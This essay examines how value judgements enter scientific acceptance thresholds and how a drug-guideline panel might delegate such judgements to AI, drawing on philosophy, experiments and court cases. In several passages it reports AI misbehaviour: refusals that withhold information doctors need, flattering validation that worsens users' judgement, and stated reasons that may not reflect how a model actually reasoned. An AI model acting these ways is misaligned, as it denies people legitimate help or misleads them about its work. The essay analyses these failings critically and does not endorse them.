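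- How high is high enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.
- So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner's argument that scientists, as scientists, make value judgments applies even to a scientist with no prejudices. He avoided two weaker arguments for this conclusion, that scientists choose which problems to study and that they have ordinary human prejudices. A defender of value-free science can reply to the first that choosing a problem comes before the science, and to the second that prejudice is bad science.

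Richard Rudner compared two hypotheses from industrial quality control: that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People would want much stronger evidence for the first, because a mistake could kill someone. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves the question in that form.

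### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, C1 the cost of wrongly accepting it and C2 the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Someone who accepts the claim is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p)C1. Someone who rejects it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost of rejecting is pC2. Accepting is better when

(1 − p)C1 < pC2

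which is the same as

p > C1/(C1 + C2)

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. It depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other, so the panel has to state that ratio but doesn't have to put a price on a death. The table shows the decision when the probability that the drug does more good than harm is 80%, with the loss from wrongly withholding it set at 1.

| Cost of wrongly recommending | Threshold | Expected cost of recommending | Expected cost of withholding | Better decision |
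|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 | Recommend |
| 4 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| 9 | 90% | 1.8 | 0.8 | Withhold |
| 19 | 95% | 3.8 | 0.8 | Withhold |

The same evidence leads to opposite decisions when the two errors are equally bad and when one is nine times as bad as the other. The formula also converts a threshold back into a ratio. A panel that requires a 95% probability is acting as if wrongly recommending the drug were 19 times as bad as wrongly withholding it. Members who find that ratio absurd should lower the threshold.

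Values make no difference when the evidence is strong enough. If the panel is 99.99% sure that a trial reported 14 deaths, it should accept the number unless wrongly accepting it is more than 9,999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Rudner is right that the claim is not certain, but people with very different values would all accept it. His argument matters in practice for claims whose probability falls between the thresholds that reasonable people might choose.

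The 5% significance level common in medical research limits how often a useless drug will appear to work. People often confuse it with a threshold for how probable a claim must be before it is accepted. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and their trials detect 80 of those. At the 5% level, 45 of the 900 useless drugs will also appear to work. Of the 125 drugs with a significant result, only 64% work. That probability justifies accepting the claim that a drug works only if wrongly accepting it is less than about 1.8 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it.

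The derivation assumes that the panel has only two options, though a real panel could also wait for another trial. It also puts all harms on one scale, even when they fall on different people. The patients who die of a side effect are not the ones the drug would have saved, and some people think it is wrong to trade one group's deaths against the other's.

### Could scientists report only probabilities?

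Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should instead assign probabilities to hypotheses and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The probability might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" therefore can't serve both the vet and the doctor, but each of them can compare the same probability with their own threshold.

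AI systems make this proposal more practical than it was in 1956. A printed guideline gives every reader the same verdict, but an AI system could give every doctor the same probability and then compare it with a threshold that each doctor and patient supply.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. This could lead to an endless series of probabilities about probabilities, but in practice a statistician can vary the doubtful assumptions, report how far the estimate moves and stop there. Jeffrey's argument seems stronger, although he admitted that his view has other difficulties. For example, physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without a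 probability.

A stronger reply, from Douglas (2000) in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, is that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report. She describes a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of female rats' livers three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists of 1990 disagreed and decided by majority vote.

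Counting every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer, which may lead to weak regulation and harm to the public, while counting every one as cancer may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider the consequences of each kind of error. Regulators could not do this for them later, because the totals they read don't show which growths were borderline.

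An AI system that extracts data for the panel makes similar choices. Suppose a patient on a drug that causes dizziness dies after a fall. The system has to record the death as related to the drug or not, and its choice affects the estimate. The panel could ask the system to run the analysis both ways. If the probability of a net benefit is 88% when no borderline death counts against the drug and 72% when all of them do, the system can report both figures. A panel with a threshold of 50% can ignore the difference, but one with a threshold of 80% has to look at the borderline deaths. Classifying every case twice would be tedious for people but is easy for a system, though it can only be done for choices that somebody has noticed.

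Douglas also argues that because scientists have authority, other people act on what they affirm. She thinks scientists therefore share responsibility, as anyone else would, for the foreseeable consequences of being wrong.

### Belief, hedging and conditional advice

In *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960) and later work, the philosopher Isaac Levi separated deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. A scientist who only wants the truth can treat all errors as equally serious, and needs only to choose how cautious to be. Particle physicists come close to this. Before announcing the Higgs boson in 2012, they required a result that chance would produce only about once in 3.5 million attempts if the particle didn't exist. A false discovery would have misdirected later research, so they had a reason for caution that did not depend on anyone's health or money. Critics reply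 that inquiry is seldom so free of practical concerns. Even if Levi is right, the panel can set those concerns aside when it estimates the drug's effect but not when it votes, because a recommendation is an action.

Another way to keep values out is to weaken a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* discusses such a proposal by the philosopher Gregor Betz, who wants scientists to qualify their claims until they are about as certain as "coal burns". The panel might write, "Assuming that older patients respond as younger ones do, the drug reduces deaths." But a claim hedged this heavily may not help a doctor whose patient is 80. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* supports hedging more narrowly, when the unhedged claim depends on standards that much of the public doesn't share.

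Advisers also can't always choose how to express their uncertainty. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, argues that Rudner's conclusion holds for scientists who must communicate in a prescribed form. Many guideline panels, for example, must grade evidence as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. A statistician whose confidence lies between "moderate" and "high" has to round it, and rounding up carries different risks from rounding down.

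In *Hypothetical value judgements*, Schurz (2024) argues that scientists should make their findings useful for other people's values without basing the findings on values of their own. They can do this with conditional advice, which leaves the value judgement to the people being advised. For example, seismologists who are 95% sure that no strong earthquake is coming can tell residents to leave if the residents think being at home during one would be at least 20 times as bad as evacuating.

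Jeffrey's and Schurz's proposals suit delegation well. Without choosing a cost ratio, a system can estimate a probability and calculate the ratio at which the decision would change. Someone still has to choose the ratio before the panel can vote.

### Choosing a threshold, applying it and asking people what they value

People often treat three functions as one, though the panel could delegate each separately: choosing the threshold, applying it, and finding out what the people affected value.

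Applying a threshold is the easiest step to delegate. If the panel has set the threshold at 90% and the estimate is 80%, a spreadsheet can show that the drug falls short. Delegation is harder when the panel states its threshold in words, such as "recommend the drug only if the benefits clearly outweigh the risks". A model that applies this instruction has to interpret "clearly", and in doing so it sets part of the threshold.

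Finding out what people value is empirical work. Researchers can ask patients how many fatal side effects they would accept for each death that the drug prevents. A model could conduct the interviews in many languages and group the answers, and the panel could check its work against the recordings. Having a model predict the answers without asking anyone is riskier. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with American opinion polls and found substantial mismatches, which remained even when the models were told to answer as members of a particular group. Newer models may predict better, but the panel would still need to survey some patients to find out.

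A panel that knew exactly what patients value would still have to decide how to combine their values into one threshold. Suppose 60% of patients think that wrongly recommending the drug is 4 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, 40% think it is 19 times as bad, and the probability of a net benefit is 85%. If the panel follows the majority, it sets the threshold at 80% and recommends the drug. If it uses the average ratio of 10, it sets the threshold at 91% and withholds the drug. Choosing between the majority and the average is another value judgement. The panel can sometimes avoid this choice by letting each patient decide with a doctor, but not if the health service has to decide whether to buy the drug for everyone.

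A model can help the panel choose a threshold. It could list the consequences of each error, or point out that the panel used a ratio of 4 for a similar drug last year. It could also propose a ratio, but no test set would show whether the proposal was right. *UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates models when some errors are worse than others, closely ties the weight given to each error to how people value the outcomes. Tomašev and colleagues similarly say that subjective tasks in general typically need a person to specify the values and give repeated feedback.

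The case for keeping the choice of ratio with people rests more on who is entitled to make it than on who is better at it. Panel members may also choose badly, some may have ties to drug companies, and a well-designed model might propose a fairer ratio. That is a good reason to consider the model's proposal, but a weaker reason to adopt it without a vote, because the health service can question panel members about their choice and replace them.

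### Do models adjust to stated stakes?

If a panel does choose a threshold, it might tell the model how serious each kind of error is. Experiments usually do this with a scoring rule like the one Kalai and colleagues proposed. One prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), for example, took off 100 points for a wrong answer, so answering would give the best expected score only if the answer was more than 99% likely to be right.

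*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarises several such experiments, and the results are mostly discouraging. In RiskEval, by Wang and colleagues (2026), models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. In a 2025 experiment, frontier models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but still departed from the choices that would have earned the most points.

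The way a prompt offers abstention can affect a model's answers more than the stakes do. Zong and colleagues (2026) found that models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for an error. When they explicitly told one small model, Llama-3-8B, that it could say "I don't know", the share of questions it answered fell sharply. Kim and Jung (2026) likewise found that an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. A panel that writes "be careful, lives are at stake" may therefore get a system that abstains more often but doesn't apply the threshold the panel wanted.

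In the 2025 experiment, models chose better when they split the task into steps, first answering, then estimating their confidence, and then working out the expected value of answering. RiskEval's scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold afterwards to the model's stated confidence. These results suggest that the panel should get the probability from the model and have an ordinary program compare it with the threshold.

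These experiments used quiz questions and points, so they are only indirect evidence about a model that drafts medical advice. The panel could run a more direct test by giving the system the same trials twice, describing a side effect as a mild rash the first time and as fatal the second. The estimated probability that the drug prevents deaths from the disease should stay the same, because the severity of a side effect is not evidence about that benefit, but the recommendation should be more cautious when the side effect is fatal. If the estimate changes too, the system is letting the stakes affect its assessment of the evidence, and nobody can apply a separate threshold to the result.

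### Thresholds hidden in generated text

A generative AI system makes many small value judgements as it writes, without stating the thresholds it applies. Suppose it summarises a drug's effects in 200 words and leaves out a fatal reaction that occurs in 1 in 5,000 patients. If a health service gives the drug to 500,000 people, about 100 will die of that reaction. Every sentence in the summary may be true, but anyone who relies on it has accepted a judgement that the reaction was not worth mentioning.

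The firmness of the wording also affects whether readers accept a claim. If the system writes "the drug reduces deaths" when its evidence supports only "the drug probably reduces deaths", readers may take the claim as settled. The system has in effect accepted it for them, at a probability that nobody chose. Vague terms cause a similar problem, which *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) treats as a source of epistemic risk. A "serious side effect", for example, could be one that kills, puts a patient in hospital or makes patients stop the treatment. If the system picks one of these meanings without saying so, it also determines which harms the panel will see.

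Refusals involve a threshold as well. A chatbot that declines to discuss unusually high doses may prevent some overdoses, but it also withholds information a doctor needs for a particular patient. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) trained models to express particular values. The training did not affect how well they answered questions, but it substantially changed how often they refused unsafe requests. A panel that tests only accuracy after a software update could therefore miss such a change. It would do better to compare the system's output on the same set of borderline requests and summaries before and after each update.

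Doctors also have unstated thresholds, but these differ from one doctor to the next, while a single change to a chatbot's threshold can affect many patients at once. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million medical questions a month and 1% of them are close enough for the threshold to matter. If the developer makes the model slightly more cautious, 100,000 answers a month may change in the same direction. Patients who would have preferred the less cautious advice won't know they missed it, and they had no say in the change.

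But every system needs some default, and a shared default has an advantage over thousands of private ones because people can examine it. Outsiders could measure and publish a model's attitude to risk if it is consistent, as *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports for some models. Karnatak and colleagues argue that users should be able to find out which assumptions and omissions shape an output, and to question or override it. For the panel's drug, adding one sentence would help users a lot: "This advice changes if you think a harmful treatment is more than four times as bad as a missed benefit."

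### Deferring to AI on moral questions

Someone who doesn't know what ratio to choose might ask an AI system and accept its answer. Many philosophers think something is wrong with deferring to anyone on a moral question, though not with deferring to a doctor on a medical one. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Alison Hills (2009) explains this by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. A person who understands why an act is wrong can explain the reasons and apply them to new cases. Someone who has only been told that it is wrong may know that it is, but can't do either. Hills thinks people need moral understanding to act well for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others.

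If a panel member adopts a ratio of 9 because a model recommended it, she can tell a patient where the number came from but not why it is 9 rather than 4. She also won't know whether to use the same ratio for a drug with a less serious side effect.

Other philosophers defend moral deference. Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) points out that people often ask friends for moral advice, and that this can be a sensible response to their own limits or bias. David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) argues that if a person has good reason to think an adviser is more likely to be right, refusing to defer means accepting a higher risk of wronging others for the sake of one's own moral understanding. That seems self-indulgent when the harm is serious.

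Enoch's argument is persuasive if the adviser is more reliable, but this is hard to establish for a model. The panel can count how often a system extracts the right number from a trial. For moral advice, it could only compare the system's answers with those of people it already trusts, or check whether the system answers similar cases consistently. The panel can detect a bad adviser with these tests, but it can't use them to show that an adviser is better than the people who set the test. The same is true of a wise friend, though a friend usually advises far fewer people.

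In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to compare advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This is evidence of how the advice comes across, but it doesn't show that the advice was better, since the raters had no independent standard of correctness and The Ethicist is only one column.

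High ratings may partly reflect how pleasant the advice is to read. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* found that training models on values such as justice and open-mindedness made them use more empathetic language and validate the user more. It also cites research in which such flattery made users more extreme, more overconfident and less inclined to help others. An adviser that people like could therefore worsen their moral judgement.

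People also follow unreliable advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found that the version of ChatGPT they tested advised both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. Its advice still swayed participants, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. A current model may be more consistent, but its advice could still be wrong.

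A panel can reduce these problems by asking a model for arguments instead of a verdict. If the model gives the best case for a ratio of 4 and for a ratio of 19, the members can discuss both and choose for reasons they can state themselves. This answers most of Hills's objection, because the members understand their choice. The model can still influence them by leaving out arguments.

### AI-assisted deliberation

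AI can also help a group work out what its members think. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine and tested it with small groups in Britain who discussed divisive political questions. Each participant privately wrote an opinion. The system drafted several statements that the group might endorse, predicted how each participant would rank them, and used a voting rule to choose one. The participants then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

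Participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Support for the majority position tended to grow, but the revised statements also incorporated criticisms from the minority.

For a guideline panel, such a system could collect the views of hundreds of patients, whereas a meeting might hear from five. In a larger exercise in 2025, thousands of residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted and voted on ideas for the area's future, and AI tools helped to summarise the results. In both cases AI did much of the work of finding out what people valued and putting it into words, and the people decided what to endorse.

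The system still depends on some value judgements. Its designers choose the voting rule, and a different rule could select a different statement, as with the majority and the average in the panel's survey. Agreement also isn't always the right aim. If patients disagree because some fear the side effect more than the disease, a statement everyone can sign may hide the disagreement the panel most needs to know about. The panel should therefore see the original opinions and any dissent alongside the statement.

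### Does commitment require a personal stake?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe human judgement as ending in a commitment with something at stake, which a model lacks. A judge in a criminal trial can commit to a verdict without being the one who would suffer if it were wrong, so a commitment does not require that kind of personal risk. If it did, no current AI system could accept a claim in the full sense.

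If a judge sitting without a jury wrongly convicts a defendant of robbery, an innocent person goes to prison and the robber may rob someone else. The judge suffers neither harm. Courts disqualify judges who stand to gain or lose from a case, because a personal stake would make the verdict less trustworthy. Yet a verdict is about as clear a case of commitment as there is, even though the judge has no personal stake in it.

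A judge's reputation doesn't have to be at stake, because a judge who retires the next day and never hears of the case again has still given a verdict. A defender of the claim could more plausibly appeal to the judge's conscience, but that changes the requirement from bearing the consequences of an error to caring about them. People would condemn a judge who didn't care, and they might want the verdict reviewed, but it would remain in force unless a higher court overturned it.

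So the lack of a personal stake does not by itself show that an AI system can't commit to a claim. But this doesn't mean a model could replace the judge, who also holds an office and has a duty to give reasons.

The judge also doesn't choose the threshold, because the law has already set the standard of proof. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91%. The people who live under the law do have a stake in the standard it sets, since any of them could be robbed or wrongly accused. For the same reason, patients have a strong claim to a say in the panel's threshold, even if a disinterested statistician or a program then applies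 it.

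## Accountability for what is claimed

Like the judge, the guideline panel has to answer for what it decides. Suppose it recommends the drug, and a patient then dies of a rare reaction that the guideline didn't mention. The patient's doctor can expect three things from whoever is accountable:

- **Giving reasons**, by explaining why the panel considered the drug safe enough and why the guideline left out the reaction.
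- **Bearing consequences**, such as paying compensation or losing a position, if the panel was careless.
- **Correcting the record**, by changing the guideline and telling the doctors who relied on the old version.

Explanation, correction and compensation can each happen without the others. An insurer can compensate a family without anyone explaining what went wrong, and a publisher can correct a guideline without anyone paying compensation.

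The reasons a person gives for a claim have to concern that particular claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) describes a New York lawyer whose two briefs cited cases that don't exist. The court ordered her to explain in detail how she had drafted the briefs. She described her typical process, which included a manual check of every citation, but never said where the invented cases came from. The court pointed out that a manual check would have exposed them instantly, and ordered her to pay $2,500.

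Correcting an error includes rechecking the claims that relied on it. In an Oregon case summarised by the legal data company Vaquill, lawyers removed the fake cases from a document but kept the statements of law that those cases supposedly supported, which the court called a cover-up. If the panel finds an invented trial among its references, it likewise has to work out whether the recommendation still stands without it.

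An AI system can do much of this work, including drafting an explanation, finding every sentence that depended on a withdrawn trial and writing to all the doctors. A model's stated reasons may not accurately reflect how it reached its answer, so the panel should check them against the trials. People disagree about whether the system could also be accountable for the claim.

### The argument that a claim needs a bearer

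Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, argue that it could not. They write mainly about students, but they extend their conclusions to science, law and medicine. They accept that if learning and correct output were all that mattered, a sufficiently reliable system could replace human evaluation. Their argument against replacing it has four steps:

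- An epistemic commitment, such as "this drug prevents deaths", needs a bearer, meaning someone who is answerable for whether the claim is warranted.
- Generative AI cannot be that bearer.
- People cannot delegate accountability to a system that cannot hold it.
- So people must keep the final authority to evaluate claims, however capable the system becomes.

If the argument is sound, it applies even to the sealed box that is never wrong.

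The first step is too strong as a claim about knowledge. A geologist can learn from tree rings when a drought occurred, although nobody answers for what the rings show. The step is much more plausible when someone makes a claim for others to rely on. A patient can't reread the 100 trials behind the guideline, so if nobody is answerable for it, she has nobody to ask for reasons and no way to get it corrected.

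Accountability also requires more than naming who is responsible. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (Poudyal, 2026) lists the other parts of a responsibility relationship: a claim or decision, an expected action, a standard, an audience that is owed a justification, and a consequence or remedy for failure. "AI outputs should be verified" specifies only the action. A complete version for the panel might require the librarian to compare every extracted death count with the trial report before the vote and explain any mismatch to the chair, who can reassign the task.

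Poudyal examined the titles and abstracts of 366 publications on generative AI in higher education. AI was the actor they named most often, but no sentence made it responsible for anything. Of 166 statements of obligation, 33 didn't identify who had the duty, and only 2 placed it on the companies that develop or provide the systems. These counts describe how researchers in one field write about responsibility, but they can't establish that an AI system is unable to bear it.

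### Companies, insurers and withdrawn models

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be responsible in its own right. To be responsible, it must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and assess what is at stake, and have enough control to choose between the options.

They also explain why a group's position can differ from that of its members. Suppose three panel members agree to recommend the drug only if it is both effective and safe:

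| | Effective? | Safe? | Recommend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on effectiveness and safety separately, it will recommend the drug, even though two of its three members, B and C, would individually reject it. A doctor who asks B and C for their reasons will hear arguments against the recommendation, so the panel has to answer for it as a group.

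This weakens the assumption that a bearer must be human, but it doesn't show that an AI system could be one. A company has assets, an address and officers who can reply to a complaint. Its decisions also pass through people who understand criticism and can lose their jobs, so corporate responsibility may ultimately depend on human responsibility. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List himself tentatively argues that AI systems might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. He suggests allowing autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to another party.

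An organisation that deploys an AI system can already be held liable for what the system tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, even though no employee had evaluated the chatbot's answer.

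Insurance can spread the cost of errors. Suppose a system writes 100,000 summaries a year, one in 10,000 contains an error that leads to a claim, and the average claim is £50,000. The expected cost is £500,000 a year, or £5 per summary before the insurer's own expenses. If the insurer charges less for safer systems, the developer also has a reason to reduce errors. But no one learns from a payout why a summary was wrong.

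Some purposes of punishment don't require a human target. Withdrawing a faulty model prevents it from repeating the error, much as revoking a doctor's licence does. Retraining a model and replacing every copy in use can correct them all at once, whereas disciplining one doctor doesn't correct the others. It is unclear whether the threat of withdrawal could deter a model in any relevant sense, but it can deter a developer who would lose sales. Condemnation is harder to apply to a model because it seems to require someone who can understand that they did wrong.

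The second step of the bearer argument is therefore reasonable for today's systems, which have no legal standing or assets of their own. It supports a conclusion about AI "however capable" much less strongly, because whether a future system could be a bearer depends partly on what it can do and partly on which institutions people build around it.

### Must the person who answers also evaluate?

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that whoever answers for a claim must evaluate it personally. In practice, these roles are often separate. The head of a hospital laboratory may answer for thousands of blood tests a day without examining each result. Instead, she runs samples with known values through the analyser, investigates complaints and can take the machine out of service.

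She keeps some evaluative authority because she decides whether the hospital should rely on the analyser. Without that authority she couldn't correct anything, and holding her accountable would be pointless. The bearer argument therefore supports leaving an accountable person or body with the power to test a source, stop using it and withdraw its results, but it doesn't show that a person has to evaluate every result.

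Kuhn and colleagues would probably call this merely formal oversight. They compare two peer reviewers, one who reconstructs a paper's argument and looks for gaps, and one who only checks that it seems plausible. In their opening example, a graduate student is credited with a polished article even though the reasoning isn't hers. She drafted it with AI, and after submitting it she struggles to defend its main argument.

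How much this matters depends on what the audience is owed. A patient who has a blood test is owed an accurate number, and the laboratory's record can justify relying on it. Examiners are owed evidence of what the student understands, which a record of the model's accuracy doesn't provide. Doctors who read the guideline are owed reasons specific to the drug, including why the panel accepted one risk and not another. The panel can rely on a tested system for the extracted numbers, but its members must be able to defend the recommendation themselves. They need not have thought of the arguments first, because a person can understand and endorse an argument that someone or something else produced.

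### Responsibility gaps

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody would be responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. But a learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict. Matthias concluded that society would have to give up these machines or accept a gap that traditional ways of assigning responsibility can't fill.

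An obvious reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict the particular harm. Suppose a health service knows that a system invents one reference in 300, and uses its output unchecked in 50 guidelines with 60 references each. The service can't know which references will be false, but it should expect about ten false ones. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard goes further and argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology.

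Matthias's argument is stronger for harm that nobody could have foreseen after reasonable testing. Even when nobody is to blame, someone may still be able to explain or repair the damage. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish several gaps, including one in who is to blame and another in who can explain a decision to the public. A health service can close much of the gap in explanation in advance by deciding who will investigate errors and reply to doctors, whether or not it later finds anyone at fault.

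Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, extend the worry about accountability to AI agents, pointing to harm with many contributing causes, systems that act faster than people can intervene, and laws designed for human decisions. But they also think calling a system "autonomous" hides the people behind it. If an agent deletes a company's live database, people still designed its training, gave it permission to delete things, and approved its use.

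Medsker and Virmani note that the European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people claim compensation for harm involving AI. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 2026, still cover some of this harm because they include software as well as physical goods. Under such rules, victims can be compensated without proof that anyone was careless, even when nobody is to blame.

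### Vouching for a sentence

Many philosophers regard assertion as a kind of vouching. On Robert Brandom's account in *Asserting* (1983), a speaker who asserts something becomes responsible for justifying it if challenged, and licenses others to repeat it. If a doctor repeats a panel's claim and a patient challenges it, the doctor can refer the challenge back to the panel. An actor who speaks the same sentence on stage hasn't vouched for it.

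Philosophers disagree about how to classify a chatbot's output. Pritchard compares it to a thermometer reading, which people can trust if tests show that the thermometer is accurate. But a thermometer measures only one quantity, while a chatbot writes about almost any subject, so a good record on drug doses gives little reason to believe what it writes about tax law.

In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller propose the term "quasi-testimony" for machine output that works like testimony in some conditions. They distinguish it from human testimony partly because machine output follows a script in a restricted setting, which describes railway announcements well but current language models poorly. They also point out that human testimony comes from a being with moral worth, a difference that better text generation doesn't remove.

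A third option is to treat the output as somebody else's speech. Philip Nickel's *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013) calls this "proxy speech", meaning that law or convention assigns responsibility to an entity other than the system that produced the words. The Air Canada decision fits this description, because the airline had put the chatbot on its website to answer its customers.

It is less clear who vouches for text that a panel member pastes into a draft from a general-purpose chatbot. The developer's terms of use will typically warn that answers may be wrong, and the member hasn't yet endorsed the text. It seems best to treat the text as an unsigned draft. The chatbot's reliability may give the panel good reason to believe what it wrote, but readers have nobody to challenge until a person or institution adopts the text's claims.

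### Authorship without accountability

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires every author to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise it, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. In 2023 it added that journals should not list chatbots as authors, because chatbots can't be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, took the same position that year. It also pointed out that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements.

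A system could therefore do most of the work on a paper and still not qualify as an author, and the human authors have to take responsibility for its part. In ordinary collaboration, such as Hardwig's example of a physics article with 99 authors, a physicist who couldn't explain a number could refer the question to a colleague. ICMJE expects authors to be able to identify which co-authors are responsible for other parts of the work. If a model produced the number, no colleague is responsible for it, so one of the human authors has to learn enough to answer.

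The authorship rules determine who is accountable, but they can't ensure that anyone has checked the work. The biomedical papers with invented references all had human authors who were supposed to be accountable for them.

### Invented cases in court

Courts have done more to enforce accountability for AI-generated claims. The leading English example is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which a man challenged Haringey council's failure to house him while it reviewed its decision on his homelessness. His barrister cited five cases that did not exist. The reference number for one belonged to a real case about a charity's liability for business rates. She also wrote that the council was legally required to provide housing during a review, when it was only permitted to.

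The council's solicitor reported in February 2025 that he couldn't find the cases. The law centre that had hired the barrister repeatedly asked her for copies, but she never supplied them. In March the law centre sent a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the false citations as "cosmetic errors" and promised to correct them before the April hearing. Neither she nor the law centre corrected them, and she never gave reasons for what she had claimed. The judge therefore ordered them in April to pay the council £2,000 each and had the barrister and the law centre's solicitors reported to their professional regulators.

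Two senior judges then considered whether the barrister had committed contempt of court. She denied using AI, although she later said that she might have read AI-generated summaries in search results without realising it. Nobody established where the cases came from. In the judges' view, either she had deliberately included fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Each would amount to contempt, so the case met the threshold for proceedings.

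They decided not to start them, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about how others had trained and supervised her. They referred her to her regulator again, and also referred the solicitor in charge of the law centre. They cleared a paralegal, who had followed instructions and passed every query to the people responsible.

The judges dealt with a second case at the same time. In an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank, 18 of 45 citations were to cases that didn't exist, and one of the fakes carried the name of the judge who was reading the papers. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The solicitor didn't know the cases were fake, so this was not contempt, but the court referred him to his regulator too.

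The High Court of Justice said that a lawyer who relies on AI research has the same duty to check the result against an authoritative source as one who relies on a trainee or an internet search. The judges doubted that asking a tool not to answer when unsure would reduce the risk much. They also placed a duty on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers, because written guidance had not been enough.

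American courts take a similar view. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer who ran a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases didn't exist. The judge didn't object to AI assistance, but held that submitting cases without reading them would have broken the rules even if she accepted his explanation. After further false citations, she entered judgment against his client. In October 2026 she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The client lost the case because of the lawyer's errors, so the consequences don't always fall only on the person who should have checked.

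The lawyer Damien Charlotin collects such decisions from around the world in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October, Vaquill reports, the total had grown by half to 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States. American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026.

These figures don't show how often AI leads to false citations, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers prepare with it. Many entries concern people who represented themselves, some record only a warning, and in some the court never confirmed the use of AI. Only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Still, every one of those lawyers was already accountable for what they filed, and that didn't prevent these errors, though it may have prevented many others.

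The output of specialised tools still needs to be checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. In the American cases, the duty to check applies regardless of the tool.

### The signature and the decision

A lawyer can look up a case, but in other settings the person who signs has no practical way to check what they are approving. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such an arrangement in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023.

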